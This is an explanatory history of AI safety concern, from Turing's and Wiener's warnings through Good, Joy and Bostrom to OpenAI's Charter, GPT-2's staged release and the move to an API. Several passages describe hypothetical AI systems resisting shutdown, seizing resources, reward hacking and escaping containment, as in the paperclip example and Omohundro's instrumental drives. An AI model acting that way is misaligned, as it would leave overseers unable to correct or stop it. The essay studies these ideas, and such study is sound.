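# Concern about AI safety and how frontier developers have responded to it, from 1950 to 2026

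## Early warnings about intelligent machines, 1950 to 2015

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through the people who use it or through its own behaviour. Mathematicians described machines escaping human control in the early 1950s, when no computer could play a decent game of chess. For decades afterwards, most of the people who worried about such machines were not the ones building them. Now the companies that train the most capable systems, known as frontier developers, say themselves that the risks grow as their systems improve. The question is whether acknowledging a danger leads a developer to test, restrict, delay or stop anything that it would otherwise have gone ahead with.

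In this report, a model is the program produced by training on data. Its capability is the most it can do, which may be more than it usually does or than its developers allow. Misuse is harm that people do by using a model for attacks, weapons or fraud. Loss of control is harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions and that nobody can readily stop. Alignment is the work of making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, defines alignment more widely, since the values to be matched may belong to a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The wider definition is useful because a model that perfectly obeys a bad owner is still dangerous.

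### Turing and the machines that take control

Alan Turing, who had set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, spoke about thinking machines twice on BBC radio in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) asked listeners to suppose that such machines were possible and to consider the consequences. Once machines had begun to think, he said, they would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, pointing to the same idea in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In the other talk, he said people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought the danger was some way off, but that if it came at all,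 it would come within a thousand years.

Turing's reasoning is thin. It relies on little more than the premise that nothing limits intelligence to the human level, and it doesn't explain why a more intelligent machine would take control or how it could. Turing also didn't call for any action.

Readers have disagreed ever since over whether this was a warning. Two years earlier Turing had told *The Times* that another machine would best appreciate a machine's sonnet, and the *British Medical Journal* supposed that he was not altogether serious. In 2004 Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the 1951 predictions as "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2015 that Turing was engaged in "gentle mockery" of the fear of runaway AI, though with a serious edge. Others have instead portrayed him as a Frankenstein. His biographer Andrew Hodges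 saw in him "the proud irresponsibility of pure science".

Turing certainly mocked the fear of thinking machines. In the *'51 Society* talk he teased intellectuals who feared for their jobs, and in his 1950 paper he gave the name "heads in the sand" to the objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate. But he made the same argument in some form every year from 1947 to 1951, which suggests he was serious about it. He probably believed his forecast that machines would take control and laughed only at the dread. If so, he is an awkward ancestor for AI safety, because he did not obviously mind the prospect.

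### A purpose badly stated

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, was very concerned about intelligent machines. He could cite a working example, an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). In its simplest form, such a program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning version also reviews the record between games to work out which weights would have gone best with winning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat the person who wrote it.

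Wiener concluded that a machine that beat its maker at checkers had escaped his effective control. This overstates things, since the maker could still unplug it. Wiener's argument about speed is stronger. A fast machine can finish a task before anyone understands its method, so its overseer may not know when to switch it off, and criticism comes too late to matter. He compared the overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stay on his feet because he does not sense the position of his limbs.

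A machine's speed would matter less if it did what its owner wanted, but Wiener expected it to do what the owner had said. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's grimmer example was nuclear war. The builders of a war machine would have to train it on war games, because collecting enough experience from real wars would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might well win on points by sacrificing national survival. Wiener's conclusion, which much of the later work on alignment restates, was that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

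Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or derived from them by rules the programmer set. To think otherwise, he said, was to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

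Wiener had anticipated this objection, and his paper opens by rejecting the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in. Samuel's reply largely fails to answer him, because the bottle factory ruins its owner without having a will. It acts on the kind of subsidiary intention Samuel described, correctly inferred from an incomplete instruction. Samuel was more convincing against Butler's picture of machines that rise up and dominate, which Wiener also invoked, rather loosely, when he compared the intelligent machine to a Greek slave cleverer than his Roman master.

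Samuel (1962) opened *Artificial Intelligence* by stating that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". His view had not softened nearly twenty years later, when he reviewed an essay that Wiener had written in 1952, before Wiener became worried. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised the essay as level-headed, but called the older Wiener's state of mind an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged his fears "largely unjustified". Yet he also noted how far computers had exceeded Wiener's expectations in storing and processing information, and in another draft Samuel (1981) supposed that the latest chips would have made Wiener even more anxious.

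By 1981 the record favoured Samuel, since computers had spread widely and done a great deal of good. But Wiener's argument concerned machines that learn, act quickly and cannot be called back, and few computers in 1981 fitted that description. Samuel's strongest premise, that a machine follows rules laid down by its programmer, has held up less well than his conclusion. It was true of a checkers program, but the programmer of a modern neural network lays down a training procedure, and whatever rules the network follows come from the data.

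Wiener ended his paper by discussing science itself. He rejected "the naive assumption that the faster we rush ahead" to use new powers, the better, but he did not propose any policy on that basis.

### Machines that design machines

Turing had only asserted that the change would be fast. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason to expect it. In an early version of the argument (Good, 1962), engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for only a little more. They educate the baby Newton, teach it how it is built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor.

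The version that people quote came a few years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

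"Unquestionably" was too strong, because the inference depends mostly on a premise that the famous passage leaves out. For an explosion, each generation must improve the next by enough to keep the process going. If a large gain in intelligence makes the next design only slightly better, or if the work has to wait for experiments and chip factories, the same loop produces slow improvement.

Retellings tend to omit that Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon. His essay begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted by Burden). Good had noticed the control problem but left it to the machine to solve. Only others turned his argument for haste into a warning. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and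 novelist, discussed the intelligence explosion in a 1993 essay and listed "physical extinction of the human race" among its possible results. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was optimistic about the same idea and gave 2045 as the date.

### Weapons made of knowledge

The next warning came from inside the computer industry. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, traced his unease to a chance meeting with Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (manufacturing at the molecular scale), and was particularly worried about who would be able to use them. In the passages reproduced on a University of Washington course page, he argues that these technologies will need neither large facilities nor rare raw materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Individuals and small groups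 could then cause accidents or commit abuses, and Joy coined the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the result.

Unlike Wiener, Joy proposed a remedy, a broad public discussion. Dixon (2000), in *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems*, reported that he even raised voluntary relinquishment, meaning that scientists would give up certain lines of research. His model for the discussion was the Pugwash conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. In a passage quoted in PrincetonInfo's *Manifest Technology*, Joy wrote that those meetings began "roughly 15 years too late", and he thought the new discussion was already late too.

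Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that the developments were inevitable and that people should aim for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The disagreement is about coordination. Giving up the technology may achieve a great deal if enough of those involved can agree to do so and can check on each other, but if somebody will build it anyway, giving it up achieves nothing and leaves the work to less careful people. Neither man had a way to settle which is the case, and frontier developers and their critics still disagree about it.

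### Intelligence without good sense

By then a few people had begun to treat the risks from intelligent machines as a separate field. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, initially to build safe advanced AI. According to Burden, the institute later stopped trying to hasten such systems and turned to their dangers. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, brought the existing arguments together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

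His best-known example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but with a system far cleverer than any human in charge. Its only task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would make the most by turning the Earth, including its people, into a paperclip factory and preventing its overseers from interfering. Changing the task does not obviously help. Suppose the owner asks for exactly one million paperclips and then a shutdown. The system can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it counts again, and turning the whole planet into counting equipment would make it slightly more confident.

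The example relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine will therefore not adopt kinder aims merely by becoming more intelligent. The example also relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that some steps are useful for nearly every goal, so systems with quite different goals will tend to take them. Steve Omohundro had earlier listed several such steps, including self-preservation, acquiring resources and resisting changes to one's goal. None of them requires a survival instinct. A system with the goal of making paperclips has a reason to preserve itself because it cannot make them if it no longer exists.

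An off button is harder to design than it looks. Burden describes an analysis by Soares and colleagues of how much value a machine should place on letting people press it. A machine that values this too little resists being shut down, while one that values it too much behaves so badly that its overseers have to press the button. If the designers make the machine indifferent to being shut down, it has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome is less than excellent.

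All of this concerns an agent that maximises expected utility, which means it scores every possible outcome and picks the action with the best average score. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent species so far, do not obviously behave like that. The paperclip story shows what a machine that maximises expected utility would have reason to do, but the book's logic does not show whether anyone will build one.

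Concern about AI safety gained many respected backers in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's existence, drafted an open letter, circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico and published it on 12 January. More than 150 people signed at the outset, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. In four mildly worded paragraphs, the signatories said that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and that researchers should learn how to make it do what people want. A twelve-page companion document set out the research needed, from checking that a system meets its specification to the problem of control, summarised as "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

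Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated the letter, wanted common ground with researchers such as Oren Etzioni, who thought that one-sided talk of risk maligned their field. He found it, but the resulting compromise did not call for anyone to build less AI or to build it more slowly. Musk himself helped to found a new AI laboratory, OpenAI, later that year.

### Why engineers carried on

None of these warnings seems to have changed how engineers built machines. For most of the period, no machine was capable enough for the warnings to apply. A checkers program could only play checkers, and even in the early 2010s a system that recognised images could do little else. Burden describes nearly all thinking on the subject before 2000 as "extremely speculative". The astronomer Martin Rees, who was also worried about the century ahead, placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond)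 the visionary fringe".

Readers could also dismiss the fear as folklore because it resembled old stories. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines as examples of a notion that had haunted humanity since "the mists of time". Wiener had also used the sorcerer's apprentice, along with a genie and a cursed monkey's paw. These comparisons probably made his warning easier to dismiss, and Samuel exploited them in his retort about magic.

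Even an engineer persuaded by these warnings would have struggled to know what to do. Wiener asked scientists to use their imagination, and Good urged them to build intelligent machines sooner. Joy did give an instruction, to relinquish dangerous technologies, but it applied mostly to fields other than computing and was addressed to no one in particular. Bostrom reasoned about ideal agents that no laboratory could test. Of these writers, only Joy had a product to hold back.

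Faster hardware changed the situation from 2012 by letting researchers scale up neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled roughly every two years, but it began to double in a matter of months. Language models then proved surprisingly general, and one model could summarise, answer questions, do arithmetic and write code. Burden dates the rise of experimental safety research to these years, when researchers had systems they could experiment on.

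### From capability to risk

The early arguments persist in the claim that risk grows with capability, which can happen in three ways. The simplest is the one Joy described, in which people who already intend harm use the technology. The skill that lets a model help a security engineer find a flaw in a program also lets it help an attacker, and it is hard to train a model to do one without the other. As models improve, a person needs less expertise to do the same damage. But knowledge was never the only obstacle. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and practical skill, and Joy dismissed such obstacles too quickly.

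Wiener's route leads to loss of control. When a model answers one question at a time, a person decides what happens next, but a model that can work alone for hours takes thousands of steps that nobody reads, faster than any person could. Any flaw in its instructions or training can therefore do more damage before anyone notices. A more capable model may also be better at getting around the measures meant to contain it.

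Good raised a third possibility, that machines would help build the next system. If models do more of the research that produces their successors, capability rises faster, and the people responsible for safeguards have less time between generations. This is now called recursive self-improvement, which in its full form means AI systems building more capable successors without human involvement, and it is prominent in the 2026 proposals to slow development. It speeds up the other two harms more than it adds a separate one.

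Sceptics object that being capable does not give a machine a motive to take over. The most persistent of them has been Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who for years led AI research at Meta. He argues that the urge to dominate evolved in a social species whose members competed for rank, and that it has no necessary connection with intelligence. Machines have no such history, so he thinks they will not want to take over unless somebody builds that desire into them. This is close to what Samuel told Wiener, and it is a good answer to Butler and to films about machines taking over.

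The objection that machines have no desire for power doesn't apply to misuse, where a human supplies the motive, and it has little bearing on whether models speed up research. It is a serious objection to concerns about loss of control, but Omohundro and Bostrom had a reply. The machine they described needs no desire for power, only a task and enough ability to work out that interference would leave the task undone. The dispute then depends on whether real models pursue goals in that steady, calculating way, which is an empirical question whose answer may differ for each generation of models. Burden wrote that the language models of the time were simply trying to complete a sentence and had no intentions at all. That was a fair description of a model that had only been pretrained, but it fits less well once a model has also been trained extensively to complete tasks.

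### The stages of a model's life

The first phase is pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data. This phase uses more data than any later one and produces a general-purpose model, which developers can adapt to particular uses far more quickly than they could train a new one from scratch.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. IBM's checkers program adjusted its weights in a similar way. Wiener's warning applies directly, because the model learns to score highly and the score may be a poor measure of what its designers want. To practise useful work, the model also has to act by running code or operating other software. If the training environment is not fully contained,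 the model's actions can cause harm outside it long before anyone releases a product.

In testing, the developer, sometimes with outside assessors, measures what the model can do and what it tends to do. Testing is only loosely a stage, since testers examine early versions during training and continue after release. Testing for a dangerous skill carries its own risk because the model must have some opportunity to use that skill.

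During internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, often before the public has it, and often to write the software and run the experiments that lead to its successor. To whatever extent Good's loop exists, it happens at this stage, out of public view. The company then releases the model either as a service, perhaps to a few chosen customers before everyone else, or as a file of weights (the numbers that make up the model) that anyone can download. It can withdraw the service later, but it can't recall weights that others have copied.

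The pauses that developers announced in 2026 applied to different stages of development, and each pause stops only the activity at its own stage. Holding back a release keeps a model from outsiders who might misuse it, but staff may still use it to build the next one. Halting reinforcement learning stops the model from getting better at tasks and from acting in training environments, though earlier versions remain in use. Halting pre-training delays the next generation of models without restricting the current one.

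## OpenAI's charter and the staged release of GPT-2

The three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company, were already worried about the technology they were developing. One of them, Shane Legg, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the founders reportedly made the sale conditional on an ethics board to oversee Google's use of their work. Google agreed, but neither company has publicly named the board's members or published its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it restrained either company. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had spent years asking Google for more legal independence without success.

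OpenAI's founders relied on openness instead. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others announced a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges and no need to make money. Their founding statement granted that AI could do great damage if people built or used it wrongly. Their remedy was largely to share the technology. Staff would publish their papers and code, and OpenAI would share any patents with the world. Sharing helps if the danger is that one company hoards a powerful technology, but it makes Joy's problem worse, because anyone with bad intentions can download what a laboratory publishes.

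Six months later, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley turned the old worry about badly stated goals into work that an engineer could start on. Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, picked out five problems that they thought were ready for experiments. All five concern accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. The running example is a cleaning robot:

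- It may knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (negative side effects).
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may simply stop looking (reward hacking).
- It cannot ask a person to check every step, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight).
- It should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in a socket (safe exploration).
- Habits it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office (robustness to distributional change).

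Reward hacking restates Wiener's example of a war machine that wins on points in a form that researchers could test on a small program. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the 2016 paper a landmark and organises its own advice around the same five problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) is more critical, comparing three of the categories with real cases and concentrating on what such schemes overlook. The 2016 paper set no requirements for the companies that employed several of its authors. It also left out misuse, such as a forger using a model to write convincing fake news, since the model is then working as its user intended.

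### Two clauses of the Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. The Charter states that the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two of its clauses concern what OpenAI would give up for safety.

In its charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing safety and policy research would become more important. This forecast didn't specify which results OpenAI would withhold or who would decide, but it did abandon the company's 2015 assumption that openness and safety go together.

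In the other clause, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

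Few companies have promised in writing to help a competitor win, as OpenAI does in its Charter. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the competitor was safety-conscious, and nobody can reliably measure the odds of success within two years. The Charter also states that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that honours both commitments would keep racing until a rival had almost won, and by then it would have helped create the rush that the promise was meant to prevent.

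OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list from OpenAI's chief executive, leaves out the promise. It says instead that OpenAI may at times need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. This goes a little too far, as the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But the company is plainly less enthusiastic about the idea than it was, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, favour a market in which many companies succeed.

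OpenAI also changed the wording of its mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared versions of the statement and found that the 2024 one had been cut to a single sentence that didn't mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the removal of the word "safely" with the company's restructuring into a for-profit. On its own, the new wording is weak evidence about conduct, since a company can drop the word and keep the practice, or the reverse.

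### What OpenAI held back in February 2019

OpenAI acted on the publishing clause within a year. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, found through links that users of the discussion site Reddit had rated well. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening, sometimes coherently for more than a page. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, but it also made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

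OpenAI released a technical paper, some code for generating text and a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size. It withheld the weights of the full model, the dataset and the training code. It warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked posts on social media, or automate spam and phishing, but its list of risks did not include loss of control.

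OpenAI quoted the Charter's publishing clause, called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, and acknowledged that the decision might be wrong. It pointed to biotechnology and computer security, where researchers had long debated what to publish. It conceded that other laboratories could reproduce the model, and said that withholding it would only limit who did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

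The plan to publish in steps came only in May, when OpenAI released a second, larger version and introduced the term "staged release", meaning the gradual publication of a family of models with time after each step to look for harm. MIT Technology Review correctly described this as a change of position, since in February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In November OpenAI nevertheless referred to its "original staged release plan".

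*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the staged release, gives the month of each step. ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) dates the last step to 5 November. OpenAI's first posts listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so both sets of numbers are in use. The credibility scores come from a survey described below.

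| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Published with it | Mean credibility (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Technical paper, code for generating text | Not surveyed |
| 355 million | May | Sample texts from all four sizes, a simple detector | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | First version of the report, a model-sharing agreement | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | A stronger detector, the updated report | 6.91 |

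### What OpenAI looked for between stages

In May OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed before the second release: how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much a human had to help, how soon others would publish something similar, whether there were signs of misuse, and how much people wanted the model for good purposes. It set no threshold for any of these factors at which it would stop, so outsiders could not predict its next decision or show afterwards that it had broken its own rule.

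Four institutions studied the unreleased models. Cornell tested whether readers believed the generated texts, the Middlebury Institute looked at use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. The sharing agreement, as summarised by Solaiman and colleagues, required a partner to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it and to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds.

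That was a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it gave the developer a veto over research on its own product. In 2019 OpenAI had no neutral board to choose who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes such a "staged release board", so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

OpenAI's staff looked for misuse by monitoring online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, mostly with little technical understanding, but no clear sharing of malicious code. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have drawn the attention of would-be abusers. They acknowledged that monitoring forums could detect amateurs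 but was unlikely to detect a government or a well-organised criminal group, and added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

### How credible people found the texts

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her collaborator Miles McCain asked people to read news stories that GPT-2 had generated from the opening of a real *New York Times* article. In their first experiments, a person picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts, as a propagandist might. About 66% of readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible, and about 75% found the stories from the two larger versions credible. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group believed GPT-2's articles, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles. The groups were fairly small, with 125 people for each version of the story in the first round, according to *All the News that's Fit to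 Fabricate* (2020), a later paper from the same research.

Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a script removed stray advertisements. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total from 1 to 10.

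The 774-million-parameter model scored significantly higher than the 355-million-parameter one, but the full model's further gain was not statistically significant. Some readers suspected that the stories were fake news, but none said that a machine had written them. Readers tended to explain away errors if a story seemed plausible overall, although one objected to an account of two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

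In November OpenAI wrote that the small final step made it more inclined to release the full model. That reasoning is sound if the only question is what the last release adds to what is already public. But if a developer compares each model only with the one before, small steps can add up to a large change that nobody approved as a whole. The survey's scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because OpenAI's November material gives no score for a real article on the same scale.

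The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, training it a little further on narrow sets of white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The resulting models wrote propaganda that mostly kept to the intended ideology and quickly picked up its vocabulary. OpenAI reported this and released the full model anyway. It gave more weight to the absence of visible misuse than to a demonstration that misuse was feasible. That was probably the right decision for a model this weak, but the same rule would be reckless for a model that could do great harm the first time someone misused it.

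### How well detectors worked

If software could reliably detect machine-written text, fake news would matter less. OpenAI's first detector, a simple program that compared word frequencies, was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 93% to 97% when OpenAI restricted GPT-2 to the 40 most likely words at each step, which made the writing more predictable. OpenAI also tried using GPT-2 itself as the detector, judging each text by the probability the model assigned to it. This was right 83% to 85% of the time on text written under the same restriction. Accuracy dropped to 76% when the researchers fine-tuned the generating model on Amazon reviews but kept the original GPT-2 as the detector.

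The detector that OpenAI published in November was a neural network that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. The test used equal numbers of human and machine texts, and the detector's flags would be less reliable where machine text is rare. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector were right about 95% of each kind, then out of 10,000 articles it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 human-written ones. About five in six of the flagged articles would therefore be human-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

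Solaiman and colleagues also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and they expected this to continue. They recommended relying on other signs as well, such as how fast an account posts and who it is connected to. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector helped people who wanted to evade it.

### The objections

Many academics disliked the decision from the first day. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of language researchers as largely negative. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press coverage. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the affair a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, saying it had done good work, inflated the work's importance by withholding it and got to talk about saving the world. Anima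 Anandkumar of Caltech called the decision the "opposite of open" and accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing science.

OpenAI may have wanted publicity and also meant its warning about GPT-2. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that selected news outlets could try a demonstration of the full model when most researchers could not, which made the charge of publicity-seeking easy to believe. But the nine months of surveys, legal negotiations and forum monitoring that followed suggest that the concern was sincere, because a publicity stunt would not have needed that much work.

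The complaint about open research is stronger. Scientists check a result by reproducing it, and they could not examine the biases or weaknesses of a model they did not have. OpenAI responded with the partnerships, but these reached only four institutions, and each took long negotiations. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. It answered the argument that society had survived Photoshop by saying that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

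By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two students at Brown University did publish a similar model that month, partly to show that it could be done. These replications fit Kurzweil's objection to Joy that somebody else will build the technology anyway. OpenAI's caution had delayed the release of such a model by about six months, partly because people such as Leahy cooperated.

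### A rehearsal for stronger models

OpenAI answered its critics by arguing that the field would one day have models that really were dangerous to publish, and should work out beforehand how to handle them. It never claimed that it could keep GPT-2 secret for good. By November other organisations had released larger language models, so holding back the last version no longer protected anyone. OpenAI completed the staged release anyway, to give developers of "future powerful models" a full test case.

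Some laboratories copied the approach. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first held back the large versions of Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, decided not to release some of its own, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a version as small as models already public. But none of these groups had much money at stake in the release. The practice was also easily disrupted. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how Stability AI began in 2022 by hosting its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before a planned release of the weights, which leaked after 12 days.

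OpenAI later changed its account of the episode. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which appeared around March 2025, describes the handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when the company expected AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. OpenAI argues there that if progress comes in small steps, it is better to deploy iteratively, which means releasing each system, watching how people use it and improving the safeguards for the next one.

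Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote on X, Nolan reports, that none of the caution had depended on a sudden leap and that releasing GPT-2 in steps was already iterative deployment. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would let it keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The 2019 documents largely support him. The February announcement was about fake news and phishing, and it doesn't mention the arrival of AGI.

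Altman gave OpenAI's most recent verdict in April 2026, calling the fear of releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but crediting it with leading the company to iterative deployment. He is probably right about GPT-2, as the full model has been public since 2019 without any obvious disaster. But OpenAI did not know that in February 2019, and the mistake lost it little beyond some academic goodwill. The staged release also differed from iterative deployment. With GPT-2, OpenAI studied the effects of a small model before releasing a bigger one that it had already built. Iterative deployment, as OpenAI came to use the term, relies more on public use of the newest model to reveal its problems.

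### From a download to an interface

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, through an interface known as an API instead of releasing its weights in stages. Customers applied for access, sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation. Because OpenAI kept the weights, it could turn applicants away, watch for abuse, cut off offenders and add filters later.

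OpenAI gave three reasons for the choice: it could respond to misuse more easily, few outsiders could afford the hardware to run such a large model, and the fees would pay for further research. The need for revenue had become pressing by then, because OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm with capped investor returns in March 2019, a month after the GPT-2 announcement, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it that July. A business that sells access to a model also has a commercial reason to keep competitors from downloading it. The restriction on access therefore survived commercial pressure mainly because it was good for business, and the move to an interface doesn't show how OpenAI would have acted if safety had cost it revenue.

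An interface also makes a model easier to use, including for harmful purposes. Solaiman and colleagues had warned that somebody would eventually build a public interface for producing synthetic text at scale, and that unskilled people could then do what had previously required some programming. They called this a "substantial threat". An interface run by a company that monitors its customers is safer than the anonymous tool they seem to have had in mind, but only if the monitoring works.

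The change also limited researchers, who could query GPT-3 on OpenAI's terms but could not inspect its internals. They increasingly learned about the risks of OpenAI's models from the company's own documents, such as the 2023 system card for GPT-4. Control over access later made the limited releases of 2026 possible. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025.

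## The 2023 letters on AI risk and what companies did next

### What OpenAI tested in GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the months before its release in March 2023 testing it and adding safeguards. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. In 2019 OpenAI had worried mainly about what people might do with GPT-2's text. With GPT-4, its concerns also included weapons, cybersecurity and the chance that a model might begin to act on its own.

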